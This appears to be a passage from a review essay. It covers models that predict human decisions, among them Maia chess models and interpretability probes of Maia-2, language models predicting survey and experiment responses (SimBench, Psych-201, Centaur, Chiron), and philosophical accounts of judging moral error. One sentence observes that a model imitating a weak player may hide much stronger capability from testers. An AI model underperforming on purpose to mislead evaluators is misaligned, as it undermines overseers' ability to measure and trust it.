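| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

With 1,000 games, the personal model probably learned chance patterns in the sample, as the flexible rule did in the comparison with simple heuristics. More computing power would not have fixed this, but training on other people's games can. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) presents Maia4All, which adds a description of the individual player to Maia-2's description of each rating level. It first learns from prototype players with about 2,500 games each, and can then adapt to a new player from as few as 20 games.

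The personal models also capture how people differ in their mistakes. McIlroy-Young and colleagues took 100 games by one of the 400 players, ran every personal model on them, and picked the player whose model predicted the most moves. This identified the right player 98% of the time, compared with 0.25% for guessing. When they used only the player's blunders, the method was right 99% of the time. A simpler method that used only the size of each player's errors was right at most 1.4% of the time.

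These results suggest that a single number, such as the β of a Boltzmann model, leaves out most of what is distinctive about a player's mistakes. The two kinds of program could also be used together, with an engine finding a player's blunders and the personal model picking out those that are typical of her but not of other players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues think these would be good positions to practise, because other people tend to get them right.

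### Predicting a mistake without sharing it

A program that predicts a weak player will overlook a threat may or may not have detected the threat itself. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated this in Maia-2 in *Playing Dumb*. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder when its rating input is low and the best move when it is high, then changed only the rating and examined the network's internal activity.

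They used probes, which are simple classifiers, to try to read 172 chess concepts from that activity, with each probe looking for one concept, such as whether a certain piece is under threat. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and for a typical concept the accuracy varied by about 0.6 percentage points across the 11 rating levels. Probes trained at one rating level also worked at the others. So the information about a threat was still there when Maia-2 predicted that the player would miss the threat.

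The researchers then retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's internal activity into a choice of move. They trained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts. On new positions, with the rating input below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Layers trained only on activity produced at the highest rating still chose the best move 80.0% of the time at the lowest rating.

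The new layers do not seem to have simply learned to play better chess in general, because a layer trained for one concept helped little with others and, at most rating levels, did worse on them than the original. The evidence therefore suggests that the rating input mainly changes how Maia-2 uses information about the position, rather than removing that information. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that this is the only way the rating has an effect. Because their concepts describe the current board, they may also have missed knowledge about plans that take several moves.

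This result is encouraging for a machine meant to help people, because it could represent a danger internally and also predict that a person will overlook it. The result is less useful for finding out why the person overlooks it. A weak player may never see the threat, or may see it and choose the wrong reply. Maia-2 can predict the same blunder in both cases, and how its network produces the prediction is not evidence about the player's mind. The result also matters to people who test AI systems, since a model imitating a weak player may be capable of much better play than its moves suggest.

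### How an engine finds mistakes

Playing strength helps directly when a machine only has to detect bad moves. A move that wins a knight but allows checkmate eight moves later looks excellent unless the machine searches far enough ahead to find the checkmate.

Engines usually score a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. To judge how serious a mistake is, researchers convert the score into a probability of winning. Jiao and colleagues use a formula from Lichess,

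P(win) = 1/(1 + exp(−0.00368 × *s*)),

where *s* is the player's advantage in centipawns. If a player in a level position makes a move that leaves him two pawns behind, his chance of winning falls from 50% to 32%. If he is eight pawns ahead and gives back two, it falls only from 95% to 90%. A common rule is to call a move a blunder if it reduces the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, so the first move is a blunder and the second isn't.

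People still have to choose the threshold and the conversion. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg converted scores using the results of Lichess games instead of a formula. By their method, a player in a level position has to fall about 1.7 pawns behind to lose 10 points, compared with 1.1 pawns by the formula. A move that loses 1.4 pawns from a level position is therefore a blunder by the formula but not by their method, even if the engines agree about the position.

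McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tried to predict blunders before people made them. They trained a network on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves, and tested it on equal numbers of each, so that guessing would be right half the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time when it saw only the board, and 71.7% when it also received information such as the players' ratings, the time left and the engine's score. The researchers had tried Maia's move predictions for this task, but the specialised network did far better.

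Groups were easier to predict. For positions that had come up many times, the researchers used networks to predict whether more than 10% of the people who faced them had blundered. The best network was right 76.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that combining many people's decisions reduces the noise.

### Difficulty, skill and time

A strong engine's top-scoring move isn't guaranteed to be better than another move, because both may lead to a draw. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, avoided this problem by studying only positions with six or fewer pieces on the board. Computers have solved all of these by working backwards from finished games, and the result of perfect play for each is listed in a table called a tablebase. The researchers counted a move as a blunder only if it turned a won position into a drawn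 or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one. Their data included 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by the world's strongest players.

They measured the danger of a position by the share of legal moves that are blunders, which they call its blunder potential, β. (This is not the β of the Boltzmann model.) If a player is *c* times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, then

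P(blunder) = β / (*c* − (*c* − 1)β).

This roughly fitted the data with *c* at about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. It gives the following blunder rates.

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Top players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

By this formula, top players in the most dangerous positions blunder more often than amateurs in moderately dangerous ones. The real data showed a similar pattern. Amateurs' errors rose more with a 0.2 increase in blunder potential than with a 600-point drop in rating. Anderson and colleagues relate this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain people's performance by their traits rather than their situation. An observer who knew only two players' blunder rates could easily mistake the one who faced harder positions for the weaker player.

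Time also mattered less than difficulty. In games with three minutes per player, the blunder rate rose sharply in the last ten seconds but was otherwise fairly flat. Players rated 1200 with 5 to 8 seconds left blundered less often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.4 than players rated 1800 with about 50 seconds left did in positions with a blunder potential of 0.8. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position. They probably took longer because they didn't know what to do, so a machine could treat hesitation as a sign that a mistake is likely.

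In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The player to move had a forced win in these positions and could do no worse than draw, so nobody had a reason to give up the win on purpose. Perhaps the stronger players had learned a rule of thumb that fails there. A machine that always predicted fewer errors from stronger players would be wrong about these positions.

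### A known goal and an exact standard

All these studies could assume that players want to win, but in other settings a machine would have to infer people's goals. Maia learns to predict moves without representing a goal separately, so it couldn't predict what the same player would do if she wanted a draw or was letting a child win.

Even in chess, the researchers had to remove data to keep the goal simple. They left out the fastest games, because players in those games care more about the clock and sometimes make bad moves on purpose to save time. Stockfish would count such a move as a mistake, although it may be the best way to win the game. Someone studying how people choose jobs or treat their friends can't simply discard the cases in which those people had other goals.

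Chess also has an exact standard, at least in positions that computers have solved, whereas people often disagree about moral standards. But standards other than perfect play can also make sense for a human player. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compares people's moves with those of an engine of about their own strength, which is closer to what can reasonably be expected of them. Anderson and colleagues point out that two moves may both lead to a draw with perfect play, while one of them sets the opponent a much harder problem. A tablebase rates the two moves as equal, but a player who wants to beat a human opponent should choose the one that sets the harder problem. To recognise that move, a machine needs a model of how people go wrong.

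## Language models as predictors of human choices

Maia can predict only chess moves, but a language model can in principle predict any choice that someone can describe in words, because its developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing. They first train a *base model*, which only predicts text. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant or a reasoner by rewarding helpful or correct answers.

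Developers can add capacity to a language model by making it larger, letting it reason longer before it answers, or training it further. Larger models tend to predict people better. Longer reasoning has made little difference, and further training can help or hurt, depending on what the training rewards.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of human answers into one test, which they released in October 2025. The questions cover gambles, moral dilemmas, political opinions and personality, and the participants came from more than 130 countries. One question describes a train that will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill two. The model has to predict what share of people chose each answer, and its score is

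*S* = 100 × (1 − *D*(people, model) / *D*(people, even split)).

*D* is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Suppose 80% of people would divert the train. An even split is off by 0.3. A model that predicts 70% is off by 0.1 and scores 67. A model that predicts 100% is off by 0.2 and scores only 33, although it has picked the more popular answer. A model that predicts 10% scores −133. (In practice the researchers divided by the average distance for the whole dataset, since people sometimes do split evenly.)

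The best of the 45 models, all of them now old, was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 40.80 out of 100. Its predictions were about two-fifths closer to the truth than an even split. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero.

Larger models scored higher on SimBench, with diminishing returns. The Qwen2.5 assistant scored −12.0 with 3 billion parameters, 23.8 with 32 billion and 27.6 with 72 billion. Larger models may do better mainly because they contain more knowledge. Across eight models, SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but only at 0.48 with scores on competition mathematics. If that pattern has held, today's models would score higher than 41, though eight models are too few to be sure.

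Longer reasoning made almost no difference.

| Model | Score with little or no reasoning | Score with more reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.80 | 39.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.55 | 33.11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 32.89 | 33.16 |
| o4-mini | 27.77 | 28.99 |

Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning is too deliberate to match answers that people gave by rule of thumb, much as adding search made Maia less accurate. They did not test this explanation.

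The models predicted stated opinions better than choices between gambles or answers to moral dilemmas. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs, even the best models often did worse than a guess that answers were evenly split. Scores fell by 1 to 5 points, depending on the model, when the researchers asked about a particular group instead of the general population. For groups defined by how religious they were, the average drop was nearly 10 points. The researchers had picked the questions on which groups differ most, so the drop is probably smaller on most questions.

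### What post-training changes

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. On questions where people mostly agreed, post-training raised scores by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as people disagreed more. It disappeared when the entropy of their answers, which measures disagreement from 0 to 1, reached about 0.8. For a question with two answers, that is a split of 76% to 24%. Above that level, the base models predicted better.

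The likely reason is that the two kinds of training reward different behaviour. Suppose 60% of people would give one answer to a question and 40% another. A base model minimises its error by giving the answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. An assistant rewarded for the preferred answer does best by always giving the first. In a statistical analysis of the pairs, post-training directly added about 6.5 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, but subtracted 1.7 points by narrowing their range of answers.

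SimBench concerns groups. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces Psych-201, a dataset for measuring how well models predict individuals. Released in May 2026, it contains nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Each record is the transcript of one person's session. A good model of people has to allow for mistakes like that of one participant who, when judging which compound words exist in English, correctly accepted "bloodshed" but wrongly rejected "seaplane".

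The model receives the transcript up to a given response and assigns a probability *p* to the response the person then gave. Its score for that response is −ln *p*, and lower is better.

| Probability the model gives to the left key | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.93 |

The last two models would both predict the left key every time and be right equally often, but the overconfident one scores worse than a model that treats the keys as equally likely.

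Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted people worse than their base models did almost everywhere, though the effects were small. They measured the gap with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of the scores. Averaged across experiments, *d* was 0.11 for training to follow instructions, 0.14 for training to reason and 0.07 for training to process images. If the scores followed bell curves, a *d* of 0.14 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the reasoning model was worse than one from the base model about 54% of the time.

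However, the gap has grown. For Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen models, *d* was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, so the wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the newer instruction-tuned models predict people worse than the older ones.

Personal details about the participants hardly improved the predictions. The researchers put a short interview before each transcript, giving facts such as the participant's age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The effect on prediction ranged from *d* = −0.02 to 0.02, and it was no larger in experiments where behaviour is known to change with age. Perhaps the participant's earlier responses, which were already in the transcript, were more useful for prediction than the interview.

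These results seem to conflict with SimBench, where post-training improved the larger models overall, possibly because the two studies obtained their predictions differently. Hu and colleagues asked the assistants to state percentages, such as 30% for one answer and 70% for another, while Binz and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to each response. An assistant might accurately describe how people answer a question without tending to answer that way itself. If so, post-training changes a model's default behaviour more than it removes information about people. Similarly, Maia-2 still represents a threat when it predicts that a weak player will miss it.

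### Are the models too rational?

Binz and colleagues suspect that base models learn human heuristics and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then replaces these with better reasoning. They ruled out a simpler explanation, that post-trained models are merely overconfident. An overconfident model would still predict the most common response as often as before, like the 99% model in the table, but the post-trained models predicted people's responses correctly less often.

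The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and on language. Binz and colleagues' explanation fits the reasoning result well but the language result less well. They attribute the language result to base models being models of human language. Training to process images also made prediction worse, although its purpose is not to correct human errors. Replacing errors with better reasoning is therefore probably only part of the cause.

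*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues which found that language models treat people as more rational than people really are. Such a model would make the same kind of mistake as the observer who assumed that Lee Sedol was a perfect player.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, examined what models choose for themselves. One question offers a certain $5 or a 10% chance of $100, which is worth $10 on average. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched sharply to the gamble once its average payoff exceeded the certain amount. The model weighted probabilities almost exactly as stated and showed little sign of loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Yet it nearly always avoided gambles with unknown odds, and it reversed the endowment effect, in which people value something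 more once they own it. Its choices therefore differed from people's in ways that greater rationality doesn't explain.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison of five models with 360 people, found other differences. In one task, players drew cards from four decks, two of which paid equally well in the long run and better than the other two. By the end, people drew about equally from the two good decks, while each model favoured one of them. In another task, people bet more as the odds improved, but o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 bet about 90% of what they had whatever the odds.

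Both studies tested the models' own decisions, so they are weaker evidence about prediction than Psych-201 or SimBench. A model that chooses rationally could still predict people's irrational choices, just as a chess master can predict a beginner's blunder without being likely to make it.

Some models readily copy human biases when a prompt describes them. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 that people preferred one of two currencies of equal value. The models then tended to choose a safe payment in the popular currency over a lottery, though less often when that choice became more expensive. The researchers also gave the models summaries of research on loss aversion. The models became more loss-averse when a summary reported a stronger effect, even though the text described loss aversion as a bias.

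The experiments used older models and did not test extended reasoning, but they show that post-training had not made those models uniformly rational. They also suggest a risk in using such models to predict people, because the prediction may depend on which research is in the prompt. In the three reviews that Yechiam and Tarabeih used, the estimated weight of a loss was 1.07, 1.31 and 1.96 times that of an equal gain.

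The clearest evidence that reasoning can make a language model more human-like comes from the button game, in which Guiomar and colleagues separated gathering evidence from interpreting it. They fitted the same behavioural model, with parameters for memory, strategy and bias, to people and language models. Extended reasoning moved the language models closer to people in how they accumulated evidence and turned it into a choice. After 15 rounds, the button GPT-5 named had an average probability, given the evidence, of 52% without extended reasoning and 80% with it.

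People play this game fairly well, so more reasoning may make a model's choices more like people's on tasks that people do well and less like them on tasks where people make systematic errors. That would reconcile this study with the others, but nobody has tested the idea directly by varying how well people do.

### Simulated negotiations

Most of these tests cover one choice at a time. In Andric's study, five agents, all played by the same language model, negotiated over a regulation for up to 15 turns. Each agent had its own objectives and could support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave. An authority would decide anything they left unresolved. The models tested included GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and a small version of Gemini 3.1.

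When the agents did not keep structured notes on the negotiation, they reached agreement in only 1 of 180 runs with reasoning off and in none of 135 with it on. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 made a counterproposal on every turn. DeepSeek's agents looked more human. In a scenario about rationing electricity, they softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs and took a different path each time, but they still never reached a deal. A researcher who checked only whether the conversations varied could have mistaken them for a good simulation.

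Holding out might have been rational, since the authority would settle the matter without penalty. Andric replies that simple programs reached agreement under the same rules. One that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs, and one that accepted a good enough outcome, like Simon's satisficer, did so in 7. When the language models wrote notes about concessions and open issues, they agreed in 141 of 180 runs.

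This shows that agreement was possible, but not how often people would have agreed, because no people took part. Real negotiations over regulations reach full consensus about a third of the time. By that rough standard, the models with notes compromised too often and those without notes far too rarely. The prompts also gave the agents objectives, so they may have been pursuing those objectives rather than behaving like people. The failure was just as common without reasoning, so reasoning neither caused it nor helped prevent it.

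### Training on human choices

Post-training can improve a model's predictions of people if the training examples are human choices. Centaur is a version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that researchers trained on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. When Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on types of experiment it had not seen in training, it predicted people better than Llama had before that training, with an average *d* of 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5.

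On SimBench, whose questions are less like laboratory experiments, Centaur scored 8.54, better than its base model but well below the ordinary Llama assistant's 16.56. The assistant did well on questions where people agree, while Centaur kept the base model's ability to predict disagreement. Hu and colleagues think the best simulators will need to combine these strengths.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments. Chiron receives some of a person's answers or writing and predicts their other answers. Its accuracy averaged 50.4% across 29 areas of behaviour, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general-purpose models. It also did better on some kinds of questionnaire that its developers had left out of prediction training.

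Chiron's advantage was larger in simulations of whole experiments, where general-purpose models produce responses that vary too little from person to person. Suppose a treatment raises people's ratings by half a point on average, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, so the effect size is *d* = 0.5. If simulated people's ratings rise by the same half point but have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the simulated effect size is 2.5. Across 25 effects from experiments that Chiron had not seen, its estimates of *d* were off by an average of 0.22, compared with 1.25 to 3.90 for the general-purpose models.

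Chiron's developers ran this evaluation themselves, but *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found a similar, more modest pattern. The study compares predicted and real answers to 22 survey questions. Training on answers from earlier surveys raised the average variance of the predictions from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 in people's answers. The training didn't improve the ranking of questions by their average answer. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.71 without this training, and 0.69 and 0.64 for the two models with it. For every model, the distribution of answers still differed significantly from people's on at least 20 of the 22 questions.

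The models in these studies seem to have learned the spread of people's choices from human data more reliably than they learned the typical person's choice.

### Does Centaur explain anything?

Centaur's developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that the model offers no mechanism for how people think, so it could at most lead to a unified model of behaviour. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly distinguishes between producing human-looking output and working within the limits proposed by theories of human learning. A model might give the same answers as people while having a far larger memory.

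One reply is that Centaur reproduces differences between people as well as their average response. In the two-step task, a person makes a first choice that usually leads to one of two situations, then a second choice that may earn a reward. Some people use their knowledge of where each first choice leads, others mostly repeat recently rewarded choices, and many mix the two. When Centaur played the task, its strategies varied across runs much as people's do, and some runs used the less effective strategy of repeating rewarded choices. A model that had learned only the best or the average strategy would not have shown this variation.

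That is good evidence that Centaur captures how people differ, but it doesn't resolve the objection, since different mechanisms could produce the same variation. The objection matters more for inferring what people want than for predicting what they do, because Centaur's predictions, like Maia's, don't separate goals from errors.

### The noise ceiling

As in chess, some of the variation in people's choices is unpredictable. The noise ceiling is the best performance any model could achieve with the information it has. Suppose someone drinks tea on 80% of mornings and coffee on the rest, with no pattern a model could detect. The best possible accuracy is then 80%, and the best possible average of the score used with Psych-201 is 0.50.

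One way to estimate the ceiling is to ask people the same question twice. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues compared predictions of survey answers with how often people repeated their own. But the rate of repetition is not itself the ceiling. The tea drinker makes the same choice on two random mornings 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time, while a model that always predicts tea is right 80% of the time. If there are two options and the rate of repetition is *r*, the ceiling is

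(1 + √(2*r* − 1)) / 2,

which gives 80% when *r* is 68%.

The formula for estimating a model's maximum accuracy from how often people repeat their answers works for one person and one question, but it can mislead when applied to averages. Suppose people always give the same answer to half the questions, and give their usual answer to the other half 60% of the time. The most accurate possible model would then be right 80% of the time. But people would repeat their answers 76% of the time on average, from which the formula would give a maximum of 86%, so even a perfect model would seem to have room for improvement. People may also remember their first answer, which makes them look more predictable than they are, or change their minds before they are asked again, which makes them look less predictable.

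Few experiments repeat every question, so researchers usually can't use the consistency of people's answers to estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach in predicting them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* instead fits a psychological model to some people's choices and measures how well it predicts other people's. The result is only a lower bound on the highest possible accuracy, so a language model that predicts better than the psychological model may be close to that limit or still far below it.

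The ceiling matters much less when a model predicts how a large group will answer, because individual randomness mostly averages out. In a survey of 1,000 people, sampling error on a 50% share is typically about 1.6 percentage points. A perfect model could therefore score close to 100 on most of SimBench, so the best model's 40.80 mainly reflects its own errors. On Psych-201, by contrast, the best model, a Qwen2.5 base model with 72 billion parameters, averaged 1.557 per response, and an unknown part of that score is noise.

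A model can also be too consistent. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* describes tests that repeated or reworded questions. It argues that people's answers vary under such changes, so a model that always gives the same answer may be less like them. All nine models it tested left out some response categories that people used in a European survey.

More information can raise the limit on a model's accuracy. Suppose a woman drinks tea on 80% of mornings and has coffee only after a bad night. A model given only her past choices could not exceed 80% accuracy, however large it was or however long it reasoned. A model given information about how she slept could be right every morning.

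## Detecting departures from a moral standard

Suppose Nora promises to help her friend Sam move on Saturday morning and doesn't turn up. A machine with access to their messages could easily detect that she broke a promise. To determine whether she fell short of a moral standard, it would also need to identify which standard applies and why she stayed away. A chess engine can identify a losing move as a mistake without doing either, because the move is a mistake whatever the player was thinking.

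The machine's task has five steps, and greater computing capacity helps more with some than with others.

1. Fix the standard. Someone has to decide what to judge Nora's act against. A machine can work out what a standard implies in thousands of cases and show where it conflicts with another, but that doesn't determine which one to use.
2. Describe the act. Nora stayed at home, broke a promise and let down a friend who had twice helped her move. With more memory and data, a machine can find facts that change the description, such as a message in which Sam told her he might not need her after all.
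3. Estimate what she knew and intended. This is inverse planning, so extra computation lets the machine test more explanations but can't replace its assumptions about how people plan.
4. Compare the act with the standard. If the standard is "keep your promises", this takes almost no computation. If the standard is to do whatever has the best consequences, the machine has to predict the consequences, and it can always use more computation for that.
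5. Allow for excuse. The machine has to estimate whether Nora could have done better with the memory, information and self-control she had. For this it needs a good model of human limits as well as a calculation of the best thing to do.

### Three standards

A machine could judge people by the values they profess. People can fall short of their own standards through ignorance. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) gives the example of someone who wants to recycle a cup but puts it in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of. People can also misapply their principles, as when racist intuitions distort the judgements of a committed egalitarian. Or they can judge correctly but fail to act, because of weak will or even low blood sugar.

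Some of these departures show up as inconsistency. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which cause more illness and death, did not. A machine could search a government's decisions for possible inconsistencies like this without determining whether quarantine is ever right. But it would have to identify which differences between the cases matter. Malaria spreads through mosquitoes, for example, so a quarantine would do much less to stop it.

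Someone who thinks promises mean nothing doesn't depart from her own values by breaking one, but other people can still hold her to a shared rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems themselves to follow shared standards rather than anyone's individual preferences. Each system's standards would suit its social role and be negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. A machine can look up a shared rule or infer it from what people praise and blame. But a whole society can share a bad rule, as slave-owning societies did. To judge the rule itself, a machine needs a standard that doesn't depend on what people accept.

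### The ideal observer

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), the philosopher Roderick Firth analysed moral statements as statements about how an ideal observer would react. On this view, an act is wrong if the observer would disapprove of it. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine and use them all at once, has no personal stake, feels no distorting emotion, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. The observer can't start out knowing which acts are right, because that would make the definition circular.

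More computing capacity would help a machine come closer to knowing and using all the facts and check its judgements for consistency. It would not make the machine disinterested, since a faster machine can still serve its owner's interests. It also would not reveal how a normal person with unlimited knowledge would react, because no such person exists to observe.

Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that we can predict the observer's reactions without being in its position, just as we can predict how a bat will react without navigating by echo ourselves. We can use the reactions of well-informed and virtuous people as a guide. His example is Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for homeless people in New York during the Great Depression. An ideal observer might disapprove of her work, or judge a white lie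 by the weather on a distant planet, but Kawall thinks anyone who claims this has to explain why.

This is persuasive for familiar cases. But researchers can check their predictions about bats by watching bats, whereas nobody could directly check a very capable machine's prediction that an ideal observer would condemn something the wisest people approve of. People would have to examine the machine's reasons instead.

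Ideal observers might also disagree. Two of them could know everything about Nora's Saturday and have no stake in it, yet one might care more about loyalty to friends and the other about a stranger's greater need. The theory would then seem to imply that the same act is both right and wrong.

In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe builds on the philosopher Thomas Carson's reply that if ideal observers agree on only some moral questions, then only those questions have an objectively correct answer. Ben-Moshe thinks Firth's observer is too godlike to guide people, and prefers the impartial spectator described by Adam Smith in the 18th century, an imagined bystander who is well informed and sympathetic. People in each society form an idea of this bystander from their experience of judging others and being judged. They can then extend it to a universal spectator, who considers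 everyone an act affects. The universal spectator rules out slavery and genocide but lets societies differ about other things. Smith observed, for instance, that manners Russians admired as polite would have seemed barbarous at the French court.

Ben-Moshe uses John Newton, a captain of English slave ships who became an abolitionist, to show how someone can get beyond the standards of his own society. In an essay of 1788, Newton answered insults to Africans with what he had seen while living among them. He had often slept safely in a house full of goods with only a mat for a door, which he would not have dared to do in London. He also described the voyage from the captives' point of view, including their fear that the crew had bought them to eat. Ben-Moshe takes this as evidence that both information and sympathy can correct a society's biases; a machine could supply much of the information.

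If Carson is right that ideal observers would disagree in some cases, a detector needs a third verdict for those cases, besides "departure" and "no departure". Ben-Moshe admits that his account assumes people already associate morality with impartiality, and a machine that used the account would depend on the same assumption.

### An artificial moral advisor

Giubilini and Savulescu think software could do part of the ideal observer's job. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* credits the idea with shifting research from machines that make moral decisions towards machines that help people make them. The advisor would gather and process far more information than its user could, and it would be disinterested, unemotional and consistent, but it would take its values from the user. Its advice would always be conditional, such as which restaurant to choose if the user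 wants to reduce animal suffering. Users who can't state their principles would answer questions about particular cases, and the software would work out rules from their answers.

Such an advisor might make extreme demands, such as telling a user who wants to do as much good as possible to give most of his income to charity. Giubilini and Savulescu consider such advice useful, because the user could then either give more or decide that he doesn't really accept the principle. Philosophers call the aim of this process reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles fit his judgements about particular cases. So when a machine finds that someone has departed from his professed values, the explanation may be that he stated them badly.

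The advisor would also help a psychopath as efficiently as a saint. To prevent this, Giubilini and Savulescu would consult moral experts and build in some basic limits, so that it never advises killing or stealing. They accept that either is occasionally right and that the advisor would be unreliable in those cases. With these limits, the advisor no longer judges by the user's values alone, and someone has to choose the experts.

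Giubilini and Savulescu describe emotions as quick substitutes for complicated reasoning, and say that the advisor would provide "the real thing". The second claim seems too strong, because no computer can calculate everything that might follow from a decision. The advisor would have to approximate too, although its approximations might well be better than a hurried shopper's.

Other critics, according to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, object that the idea assumes stable and universal principles, when people's values depend on context and keep changing. They want an advisor to prompt reflection instead of acting as an authority. Since this advisor takes its values from the user, the objection about universal principles applies mainly to its built-in limits. The objection about stability is more serious, because the advisor would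 store users' answers and apply them to later choices. If Nora told it at 20 that her career came first, it might still approve of her breaking promises for work at 40, even if her priorities had changed.

### What Nora could have done

"Ought implies can" is the principle, usually attributed to Kant, that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. If Nora was unconscious in hospital, she had no duty to be at Sam's flat. The principle is harder to apply to mental limits. Nobody can remember something at will, so if Nora forgot, she may have been unable to keep her promise on Saturday. But she could have set a reminder on Tuesday, and the machine should assess whether it was reasonable not to.

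Suppose, to use invented numbers, that setting a reminder takes one minute and her absence gives Sam three hours of extra work. If she had a 2% chance of forgetting, a reminder would have saved him 3.6 minutes on average, so she should have set one. If the chance was 0.2%, it would have saved him only about 20 seconds, so it was reasonable not to set one. A machine that didn't count her minute would find her at fault in both cases. The calculation relies on the moral assumption that her time matters exactly as much as his.

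Philosophers distinguish a criterion of right action, the standard an act must meet to be right, from a decision procedure, a method for deciding what to do. Kawall points out that the ideal observer is a criterion and needn't be a procedure. A father who runs into a burning house to save his child acts rightly without stopping to imagine what an ideal observer would think. He might deserve less approval if he did stop. A machine might apply a demanding criterion directly, but that doesn't mean the people it judges should have tried to.

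Kawall also separates right acts from justified ones. An act is justified if it is appropriate given what the person could know, and he ties praise and blame to justification. Suppose you forget your promise to meet a friend for lunch but happen to choose the same restaurant. You have done the right thing but deserve no credit. Someone who takes proper care but fails because of strange circumstances has done the wrong thing but deserves no blame.

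A machine should therefore report separately whether an act met the standard and whether the person is to blame. Suppose it discovers that Sam hurt his back because he was lifting furniture alone. The injury may make Nora's absence worse, but she is more to blame only if she could have foreseen it. A machine that can trace more consequences will more often find wrong acts for which nobody is to blame.

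### Which moral intuitions are errors?

People make many moral judgements by simple rules, such as not breaking promises and not causing deaths. In *Moral Heuristics* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that such rules usually work well but sometimes lead to mistakes, much like the heuristics that Tversky and Kahneman studied. In one experiment he discussed, people chose between two cars. In a serious accident, the driver of the first had a 2% chance of dying. The driver of the second had a 1% chance of dying from the crash and a 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag. Most people chose the first car, although it was about twice as dangerous. Sunstein thought they were applying a rule against betrayal, because the airbag is supposed to protect the driver.

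Their choice is clearly an error if all they care about is staying alive. But someone could reply that being killed by a safety device is worse than being killed by a crash, and that people may reasonably accept some extra risk to avoid that kind of death. Sunstein had no standard as widely accepted as the laws of probability, so he tried to choose examples that people with different moral theories could accept as errors.

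Giubilini and Savulescu cite evidence that people who are easily disgusted are more likely to condemn homosexuality. They treat this as a bias, because disgust need not be related to any morally relevant feature of what people are judging. They acknowledge that the bioethicist Leon Kass, who wrote about "the wisdom of repugnance", would count disgust itself as a reason. With enough data, a machine could show that disgust predicts people's verdicts better than beliefs about harm do. Giubilini and Savulescu would take this as evidence that the verdicts are unreliable, but Kass would not have to.

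One practical test is to explain the suspected error to people and see whether they change their minds. Someone who switches to the second car after comparing the total risks was probably using a rule of thumb. If she understands the figures and still prefers the first, her choice is then better evidence that she values something besides survival.

### Rules as approximations of an agreement

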